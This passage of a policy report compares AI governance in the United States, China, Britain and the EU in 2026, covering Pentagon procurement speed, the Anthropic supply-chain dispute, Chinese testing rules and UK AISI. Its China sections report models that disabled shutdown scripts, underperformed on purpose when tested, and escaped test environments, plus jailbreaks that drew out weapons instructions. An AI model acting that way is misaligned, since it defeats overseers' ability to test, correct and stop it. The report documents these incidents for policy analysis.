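According to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), Michael argued that the Pentagon had used too little AI for years. Soldiers also die because of delay, though nobody investigates the death of a soldier who might have lived if a better warning system had arrived in time. If approval takes six months and developers release a new model every three, each approved model will be two releases behind. The older model may also be less secure. Some faults appear only in use, so a force that gives operators systems early and corrects faults within days could end up with safer systems than one that tests for a year in a laboratory.

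The argument is strongest for office work. Most people who ask a chatbot to shorten a report can spot its mistakes, and if the military doesn't provide one, they may paste the report into a public chatbot. The argument is weaker for systems that help to choose targets, because the first serious error may kill people and reveal only what a test would have found. Hegseth applied the same 30-day goal to both uses.

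Courtney accepts the need for speed and proposes three review tracks. Automated checks of low-risk office tools would take 72 hours. For tools that support missions, such as aids for intelligence analysts, one service would review another's certification within 15 days. Autonomous weapons and targeting systems would go through the full test process. The first two tracks fit within Hegseth's 30 days, so the department could gain most of the speed he wanted while keeping full testing for the systems that could do the most harm. Courtney acknowledges that he has not estimated the cost.

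### The seven projects and the new command

Hegseth chose seven "Pace-Setting Projects" to show how fast the department could move, and wanted the first demonstrations with users within six months:

- Swarm Forge pairs combat units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting.
- Agent Network develops AI agents for planning and running battles, including attacks on targets.
- Ender's Foundry builds simulations.
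- Open Arsenal is meant to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours not years".
- Project Grant uses AI to plan how to deter adversaries.
- GenAI.mil gives about three million staff access to commercial models.
- Enterprise Agents develops AI agents for office work.

Public progress is clearest in two of the strategy's projects. Hegseth had launched GenAI.mil the month before his memorandum, and the Pentagon later required its staff to use it. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) reports that a special task force had placed technical experts in operational units by July. *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the department had also launched Agent Network on schedule, by late June. The same week, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders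 new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) reported continuing concerns about how the military would govern such agents. Launch dates and compulsory use show that the department can move fast, but not how well the systems work.

On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. Vincent obtained a memorandum of 30 November that set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin work (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The Pentagon planned to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. According to the memorandum, Hegseth could delegate the powers he already had if Congress did not pass the necessary legislation.

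### The dispute with Anthropic

The military was already using Anthropic's Claude on classified systems when Hegseth wrote his memorandum. The company's terms ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 it refused Hegseth's demand to drop these limits, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. On 3 March he declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which let him exclude its products from military contracts. Anthropic challenged both declarations and won one of the cases.

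| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions create the risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Position in late November 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

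Judge Rita Lin in California found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the company's designation as a supply chain risk was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude, but it could not turn a disagreement over a contract into a wider campaign against the company, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

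The appeals court in Washington considered a broader law and viewed the same events differently. The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two pieces of evidence, Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's assertion that a possible operation would break its terms. The dissenting judge thought the law required Anthropic to have hostile intentions, but the majority did not. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery, and Anthropic had since resolved the refusals.

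Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Michael still maintained on television on 20 November that the company was "definitely" a risk because it barred uses such as weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

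Competition with China does not explain the dispute well. A department that mainly wanted the best models within 30 days would be reluctant to exclude one of the country's leading developers. The judges disagreed about whether Hegseth was punishing the company for its public statements or reacting to its rejection of a contract term, but both are domestic reasons. The competition may have mattered indirectly, by making any supplier's veto over military use seem more dangerous.

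### Congress, auditors and military researchers

Congress put its own requirements into law three weeks before the memorandum, in the annual defence act that Trump signed on 18 December 2025. They are statutory, so the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive them. The Pentagon has to write security rules for AI that cover dangers such as poisoned training data and stolen models. In applying those rules to contractors, it must weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the security risks, a trade-off on which Hegseth had already taken a position. If it waives Directive 3000.09, it must tell Congress within 30 days and explain why.

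The same act requires a team to develop a common way of assessing the department's AI models by June 2027 and to apply it to the major systems by January 2028. About seventeen of Hegseth's 30-day periods will have passed by the first date and about twenty-four by the second. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the definition of a major system excludes any with fewer than 500 users a year, so it could miss a powerful system used by a small unit. Congress also ordered senior officials to form a committee on advanced AI by April 2026, but by the end of June there was no public sign that they had done so.

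The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had warned in 2023 that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on how to buy AI. Courtney finds that neither the memorandum nor the defence act fills this gap for the officers who run the purchases. He is most worried that the department handles performance tests and security rules separately. Formal testing does not have to include attacks on the model, so a system could pass every performance test and still fail against an enemy who tries to deceive it.

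Annett and Giordano, who work at the Pentagon's National Defense University, connect this kind of neglect with competition between states. They accept that rivals' plans for AI-enabled warfare put real pressure on American forces to move faster, but they argue that it can also reduce an institution's tolerance for "deep evaluation" and debate. This is their judgement, and they do not compare decisions made with and without a rival.

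In the summer of 2026, a Senate panel approved new rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The House and Senate were still negotiating the final defence bill in late November (Defense Daily, *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*).

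## China: from the 2017 plan to the safety framework of 2026

Since August 2023, companies in China have had to test generative AI services and register them with the state before opening them to the public. The United States has never had such a rule. But the Chinese checks deal mostly with the political and social content of a model's answers. To address the risks of hacking, biological weapons and loss of control over AI, the government has relied mainly on voluntary standards and on the companies themselves.

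### What the plans aim at

Four texts from the past decade set out what China's leadership wants from AI. The last one in the table is the Communist Party's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030. The legislature adopted the plan in March 2026.

| Text | Dated targets | General AI | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Generation AI Development Plan, July 2017 | Level with the leaders by 2020, breakthroughs in theory by 2025, world lead by 2030 | No date for human-level AI | Command, war-gaming and equipment |
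| Xi Jinping's remarks to the Politburo, April 2025 | None | Not mentioned | Not in the published account |
| "AI+" initiative, August 2025 | New smart devices and AI agents in 70% use by 2027 and 90% by 2030 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Recommendations for the Five-Year Plan, October 2025 | None for AI | Not mentioned | Unmanned and intelligent forces |

The 2017 plan is the only one that sets a date for overtaking other countries. China Justice Observer, a legal website, summarises the goal for 2030 as Chinese theory, technology and applications that are "generally" world-leading. The plan also sets output targets for the core AI industry of 150 billion yuan by 2020 and 400 billion by 2025, according to ChinAI Archive's *The Plan*. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the cabinet also asks civilian and military researchers to share their results and calls AI irreplaceable for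 keeping society stable.

Xi held a study session on AI for the Politburo, the party's top leadership, in April 2025, three months after the release of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that came close to the best American ones. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation from a Georgetown University research centre, shows him calling for superiority in AI and for better Chinese chips and software. Cao (2025), in *Xi urges sound AI advancement*, published in the state-run China Daily, reported the aim as gaining a "first-mover advantage". This is the language of a race, but Xi also told officials to put practical application first, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025).

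The "AI+" initiative turned that instruction into targets for science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. China Policy's *Politburo studies AI developments* notes that the government's 2025 work report had already tied AI+ to China's manufacturing strength and market size. The cabinet did not explain how it would measure the percentages in the table. The party's recommendations then called for AI+ across the whole economy and for China to seize the "commanding heights" of industrial applications. They put the military goals in a separate chapter on defence.

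Free models also help spread AI through industry. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that open models make it cheap to use AI in factories, logistics and robotics, and that this use produces real-world data. A country that wants AI in every factory therefore gains from giving models away, even if it never builds the strongest one.

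In April 2023 the Politburo asked officials to pay attention to general AI, though the Chinese term can mean either human-level AI or a model with many uses. DeepSeek names artificial general intelligence as its goal. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* finds that private companies, rather than the state, drive development. The state's preference for AI in factories therefore does not determine what the laboratories will build.

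### What "security" covers

Chinese officials describe their policy as balancing development and security. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in September 2026 that Beijing puts equal emphasis on both, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the latest official guidance, uses the same formula, but in the same sentence it makes innovation and development the "first task". TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, wrote the framework under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

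The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so it covers both malfunctions in a model and its theft by spies. It also covers political security, above all the party's hold on power, which Xi's 2014 national security doctrine treats as the foundation of all other security. A chatbot that gives a forbidden account of the 1989 protests is therefore a security failure, just like one that helps a hacker. *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Colville, Yang and colleagues funded by the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, calls this control of content "information guidance".

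Framework 3.0 also treats supplies as a security matter, listing among its risks that certain countries use export controls and technological monopolies to cut off chips, software and tools. A Chinese official can therefore justify spending on domestic chips as either development or security. In a race, the most important choice is whether to run a test that would delay a model, and the principle of balancing development and security does not settle it.

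### Testing and registering public services

The rules of August 2023 apply to AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a category that includes nearly every public chatbot. Providers carry out a security assessment and file the results with the internet regulator. In February 2024 TC260 published detailed tests for this assessment, and a national standard based on them took effect in November 2025.

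The 2024 tests divide unacceptable content into 31 kinds, starting with incitement to overthrow the socialist system and going on to discrimination, breaches of business secrets and violations of privacy. The provider has to prepare three sets of questions:

- at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 kinds. Testers put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and 90 percent of the answers have to be acceptable;
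- at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. It has to refuse 95 percent of a sample of 300;
- at least 500 questions that it should answer, including some about China's political system and history. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a sample of 300.

The third set prevents a company from passing by making its model refuse all political questions. The method suits content control, where one bad answer in ten may be tolerable because filters and human reviewers can catch bad answers afterward. It would be a poor test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, because one complete answer is enough to do the damage. None of the 31 kinds covers hacking ability or loss of control.

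The rules also exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public. A laboratory can therefore run a powerful AI agent on its own computers without registering it, although an agent can escape during internal tests too.

These checks have slowed companies down. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, recalls that in 2023 companies held up models for three to six months while regulators wrote the rules and processed the first approvals. Approval has since become more like registration, though companies still spend many hours on tests, most of them on political and social content. Regulators imposed the long delays in the year after ChatGPT's release, when Chinese developers were anxious to catch up. The party was evidently willing to let its companies fall behind for a kind of security it cared about.

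### Three safety frameworks

TC260 has published a framework for the wider risks of AI every September since 2024. The first, *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), warned that a future AI might gather resources, copy itself and try to take control from people, although Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg column, credits the third version with adding loss of control. Two months before the first version, the party's Central Committee had called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in a document that Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, considered potentially significant.

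Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. A researcher at the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called this a "major leap", according to China Daily. Version 2.0 also introduced principles for grading risks by severity (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw the new version as showing growing concern about the abuse of open-source models, alongside the party's usual attention to content.

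The committee's Framework 3.0, from 2026, describes actual incidents involving models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, models that performed badly on purpose after noticing a test, and models that broke out of their test environment into outside systems to raise their scores. The last case appears to refer to the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The committee also warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that people may lose the ability to foresee or steer the result. It criticizes closed models because outsiders can't audit the safeguards, and open ones because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can repair every copy.

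At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi had called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that artificial intelligence always remains under human control", in ChinaTalk's translation. The framework repeats that passage almost word for word. Xi also endorsed "open source and openness" at the conference. *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from the Australian think tank ASPI, traces this slogan to the 2017 plan, where it means sharing technology in general, though some newspapers took it as a promise to keep releasing model weights.

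The frameworks' recommendations are not binding, but compulsory rules may follow. According to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, three government bodies told developers of AI agents in May 2026 to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and officials have started drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. The cabinet put an AI law on its legislative programme in 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. Thorbecke reports that in the autumn of 2026 officials announced plans for legislation covering the whole life of an AI system. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from a safety research group in Beijing and Singapore, noted drafts by legal experts in October.

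China also lacks a public testing office like UK AISI or CAISI. Its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing institutions that represents the country abroad. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found no sign that it was set up to test frontier models at home. A state-linked institute, CAICT, has tested 15 Chinese models for safety, but it published most of the results without naming the models, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A company can use such a report to see how it compares with others, but its customers can't.

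### What companies publish

SemiAnalysis, an American technology research firm, examined how much of Chinese companies' safety testing an outsider can verify. It listed 857 models that Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found a safety result for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine models, or 1.1 percent, had a result available by the day of launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

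The Arabic news site Arab 48 describes the study's design in more detail. The list contained 741 models for products and 116 for research. For each one, the researchers recorded the release date, the licence and whether the weights were available, then searched model cards (documents that describe a model), release notes and technical reports. A release counted only if the company had published a figure or a substantial finding about that model, for example on harmful answers, privacy, dangerous abilities or resistance to jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's safeguards). A general statement that the company had tested the model did not count.

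SemiAnalysis also did not count a main model's result toward its other versions. This strict rule lowers the percentage. A company that tested its largest model and released nine smaller versions without separate results would score one in ten. The count also includes research models and releases from 2021, before most developers anywhere published such tests. The firm warned against ranking the companies by percentage, because they name and count versions differently. It gave no figures for American developers, although several publish long safety reports with their main models.

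So the 3.6 percent figure measures disclosure, not how many models the companies tested in private. DeepSeek, for example, describes safety evaluations and simulated attacks in its public documents. It is more worrying that by mid-September no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. Framework 3.0 and its predecessors had been describing those dangers for up to two years.

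Outside reviewers have given low safety grades to Chinese AI companies and to some Western ones. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute's expert panel gave a D or lower to all three Chinese companies it assessed, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. None of the three had a public plan for handling severe risks. But the reviewers credited Chinese rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents with giving these firms stronger basic accountability than Western ones on some measures. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies: DeepSeek, the American xAI and the French Mistral.

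Informal tests suggest that some safeguards were weak. China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reports that its staff took about five minutes to get DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max to give instructions for making explosives, anthrax and fentanyl, using a trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier. The trick worked even though both companies operated under the registration rules. The staff tested too few questions to estimate a failure rate.

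The public also might not hear of a serious accident. Colville points out in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Chinese companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but need not tell the public, and that American federal law does not require general disclosure either. Chinese laboratories have described in technical papers agents that misused network access and crashed internal systems, but none has reported an agent breaking out of a properly secured test environment. Z.ai published a list of software flaws found by its GLM-5.3 model, then took it down and said that future findings would go through state databases.

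### The changes of autumn 2026

Several companies became more careful, or at least more open, within a few weeks, and Tencent went furthest. When it released its Hy4 model on 4 November, it said that it had excluded material on breaking into computers and building hacking tools from the training data but kept material on finding and repairing flaws. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that the company's own specialists found no sign of a higher risk from the model. Tencent promised to release a safety report together with the weights. By 1 December it had published an 81-page report that included independent tests of severe risks, which Thorbecke calls a first for a major Chinese developer.

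The other changes in Thorbecke's column are smaller or harder to judge:

- DeepSeek had an outside body examine whether V4 Pro could escape human control. CAISI had already tested this open-weight model in May, so the examination came at least several months after people could download it.
- Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anyone with a copy of the open-weight Kimi K3 still has the earlier abilities.
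- Zhipu, the company also known as Z.ai, reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before releasing its weights in stages.
- Alibaba added safeguards to its new flagship and kept a more powerful version closed. It can also charge for access to a closed model, so caution may not have been the only motive.

Leaving dangerous material out of training has limits too, because people who download the weights can train the model on it themselves. Developers can also delay releases for reasons other than caution. Zhipu has allegedly postponed other releases because it can't get enough advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware.

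Stafford and colleagues' model of a race, in which a laggard that catches up can take fewer risks, offers one explanation for the change. The timing fits loosely, since Chinese models had come close to the American ones in the summer and the companies tightened their safeguards soon afterwards. A simpler explanation is that a company has little reason to limit hacking abilities until its model is good at hacking, and the incidents of the summer had shown what such models could do. The Standard reports that Kimi K3 itself got round the restrictions of a UK AISI test environment in August. In October Tencent admitted that agents it used for testing had made unintended attempts to get information from an Alibaba mapping service.

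The government moved faster to control exports of AI technology than to require safety tests, which fits the race models. On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, many of them in AI, to its export control list. The proposal would ban the export of 14 and require licences for the other 26. Exporters had to start registering at once, while officials were still taking comments on the draft, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Concordia AI did not expect the rules to end open-weight releases.

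### The army's programme and its doubts

The People's Liberation Army expects "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI speeds up reconnaissance, planning and attacks and directs groups of unmanned weapons. Xi called for a faster shift to such warfare at the 2017 party congress, and the 2022 congress gave priority to unmanned, intelligent forces. China does not publish a separate budget for military AI. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by the American researchers Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, examined nearly 350 equipment contracts from 2020 and estimated that the army was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The estimate is old and covers only public contracts, not secret ones.

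Military suppliers have since adopted commercial models. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the state arms maker Norinco had shown a combat support vehicle running on DeepSeek's technology and that many army tenders mentioned the company's models. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that a DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield situations in 48 seconds, but a commander would also need to know how many of those assessments were right.

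Chinese defence specialists have also raised that problem. Sam Bresnick, an American researcher, reviewed dozens of their journal articles in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). The specialists worried that the army lacked good data from real combat, that enemies could deceive or disrupt AI systems, that testing was inadequate and that officers could not trust machines whose reasoning they did not understand. The articles suggest that the people who advise on these weapons know they may be unreliable, though they are not evidence of what the army does in practice. Scholars who want more research money also have a reason to stress shortcomings.

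In diplomacy, China has supported human control in general terms but avoided some specific commitments. It told other governments in 2021 that weapons should stay under human control, and in November 2024 Xi agreed with President Biden that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But in September 2024 China declined to endorse principles for military AI that about 60 countries, including the United States, supported at a conference in Seoul. It has not published an equivalent of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons or its testing manual, so outsiders can't tell what checks the Chinese army has, though they can see which American checks Hegseth weakened.

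### Two readings of Chinese policy

On one reading, China controls AI more tightly than the United States does. It required registration while Washington relied on voluntary agreements, and its officials warned of loss of control while Vance declined to discuss safety. In the ChinaTalk discussion, Sheehan argues that Beijing has built the regulatory tools to deal with AI-enabled cyberattacks about as smoothly as any country could, once the party decides that they are as dangerous as forbidden speech. Thorbecke adds that a party obsessed with control has little reason to let AI escape it.

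On the other reading, the state polices content and leaves companies to manage the worst dangers while they try to catch up. Evidence from SemiAnalysis and Concordia AI supports this view. SemiAnalysis notes that binding rules mainly cover applications and their effects on users, and do not require more of developers as their models become more capable. Concordia AI's own monitoring found in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it found that several models had crossed a key risk threshold.

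The second reading better describes the rules in force. The first is largely a forecast of how officials would later use the same regulatory system. That forecast is weakened by the fact that TC260 has named loss of control every year since 2024, yet frontier developers have no duty to test for it. The mandatory standard for agents would be the first real evidence that the party is ready to impose burdens on developers to address this danger, as it did for political content in 2023.

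Rivalry with the United States gives China reasons both to develop AI quickly and to strengthen AI security. Sheehan wrote in 2024 that Chinese leaders feared falling further behind. State media treat American appeals for restraint as a trap. When Amodei and other American executives called for slower development in September 2026, China Daily described it as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA. That same week, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, cited the danger that American models posed to Chinese infrastructure as a reason to strengthen AI security. The rivalry explains much less about controls on political content, since the party censored newspapers and websites long before talk of an AI race.

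Kendra Schaefer, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, argues that Beijing takes the risks of AI seriously but rejects the idea that its own progress is the problem. In Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, she says that only a major security incident could change Beijing's policy on open-weight models. Based on its conduct during the COVID-19 pandemic, she expects that it would then close itself off rather than share what had happened.

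## Britain, the European Union and Russia

Britain, the European Union and Russia have little prospect of overtaking the United States or China in frontier models. In Stafford and colleagues' model of a race, a competitor that far behind gives up, so it has no reason to take risks with safety. Real governments still have something to lose, and may fear that investors will go elsewhere, that their industries will adopt AI too late, or that a foreign supplier will cut them off.

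### Britain's safety institute

In November 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States, China and the EU signed its declaration, which warned of serious and even catastrophic harm. Sunak also launched the AI Safety Institute, now UK AISI, at the summit. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute would test models before and after release for every kind of risk, from bias and misinformation to "humanity losing control of AI completely".

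The foreword to DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". Sputnik had made the United States hurry, but British ministers used the comparison to argue for more testing.

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 talked more about growth. In January 2025 Prime Minister Keir Starmer presented the AI Opportunities Action Plan, whose 50 recommendations covered computing power, data, skills and the use of AI in public services. The New Statesman's *Does the UK need an AI Act?* (2025) quoted his technology secretary, Peter Kyle, as wanting Britain to "shape the AI revolution rather than wait to see how it shapes us". In the same article Gina Neff, a professor of responsible AI, accused the government of treating regulation as the opposite of innovation. Mousavizadeh, in *Starmer’s AI plan confirms one thing*, complained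 that the plan was five years too late and that Britain was falling behind even Canada and France. Neither criticism shows that the plan weakened a safeguard, and it recommended continuing to support the safety institute.

### What changed with the institute's name

Kyle announced the institute's new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. It would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would share a new criminal misuse team with the Home Office. Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change".

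He was largely right about the most dangerous abilities. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that Britain could not safely ignore this. He also told the institute to test both open and closed models. Its American counterpart soon received narrower instructions to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks.

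The institute's later work supports his account. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, summarises two years of tests in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. The institute's testers also looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on many subjects. Finding one took minutes on one generation of models and several hours on a later one, but the testers eventually got past the safeguards of every system they tested. They were still studying loss of control. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that they saw early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, but only in tightly controlled experiments.

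The loss of the bias work was a substantive change. Kyle said that his ministry would deal with bias through programmes such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports developing ways to reduce discrimination. Such a programme may produce useful tools, but it does not give anyone the job of testing each new frontier model for bias.

Kyle's stated reason was that the new name matched what the public expected of the institute. The timing suggests another reason, since he spoke three days after Vice President Vance, in Paris, had dismissed talk of AI safety. Both the new name and the dropped subjects suited an American administration that regarded work on bias as political, though no public document shows that Washington asked for the change. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry,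 explained the change as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence. But the government described the institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory as a way to assess risks, which is different from helping the armed forces adopt AI.

### The British bill that has not come

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, 2025), by a Labour advocate of such a law, noted that the government had still not introduced a bill more than a year later and attributed the delay to "competing priorities".

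The evidence of outside influence is stronger for the bill's delay than for the renaming. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. It reported in June that they now wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which the two houses of Parliament were then fighting over. That domestic dispute would have delayed a broad bill anyway, but the fear of losing American investment, not the dispute, explains why ministers dropped the short bill they had first planned.

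More than 100 parliamentarians later joined a campaign calling for stricter rules and urging Starmer to resist American pressure, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. The ministry replied that existing regulators already covered AI. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes a bill to ban superintelligence that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026. The bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can displace or get round human authorities. It did not have the government's backing, and bills without it rarely become law.

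Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer in July 2026, gave AI a higher place in government. He abolished the technology ministry and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. But his government rejected proposals for a "kill switch", a power to shut down AI models in an emergency. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, a spokesman argued that blocking a model in Britain would not stop its development or misuse elsewhere. Any small country could use this argument against regulating a global technology. It is stronger against a ban than against a duty to report accidents, which would give British officials useful information whatever other countries did.

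In a speech in October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to consider ways of reporting serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, said the speech contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

On 30 November Burnham went further. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reports that he wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will lead in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI. He was responding to a letter from UK AISI, which told him there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human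 control, calls for global action*. The one bill he promised to pass, on cybersecurity, sets rules for essential services, data centres and companies that manage other firms' computers. It would help potential victims defend themselves but would not require AI developers to test their models.

### Testing other countries' models

No law requires developers to let UK AISI test their models, so it depends on their willingness. Britain has no leading developer of its own. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. In September 2026, reports emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. That month, UK AISI wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model.

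In October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list them all. In The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he admits that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* states that the Trump administration had blocked all testing bodies outside the United States, though British ministers never confirmed that their institute had lost that much access.

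The episode shows how a leading country's security measures can weaken a safeguard in another country. Britain had the money and staff to test the models and wanted to do so, but for some weeks it seems to have lacked access to at least one of them. A British law requiring tests before sale would have given the institute a stronger claim to access. But an American company could still have responded by not selling the model in Britain, and the US government could have told it not to cooperate.

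### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, bans a few practices outright, such as scoring citizens by their social behaviour. It also regulates high-risk systems, which include those that select job applicants, assess borrowers or help to run power grids. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check data quality, keep records, make human oversight possible and show that the systems are accurate and secure. The act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

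The second group consists of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Every provider must document its model, respect copyright and publish a summary of its training data. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order, counts as posing a systemic risk unless the provider can show otherwise. The provider of such a model must also test it, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect it against intruders.

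The European Commission, the EU's executive, at first presented regulation as an advantage in the competition. On its web page *AI Act*, it still says the law "positions Europe to play a leading role globally". That view lost support after September 2024, when Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former head of the European Central Bank, published a competitiveness report requested by the Commission. He warned that Europe was falling behind the United States and China in technology, and counted about 100 European laws and more than 270 regulators dealing with digital business. In April 2025 the Commission adopted an AI Continent plan to build computing centres, open up data, spread AI through industry and make the AI Act easier to follow. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said the global race for AI was far from over.

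### What the Omnibus delayed

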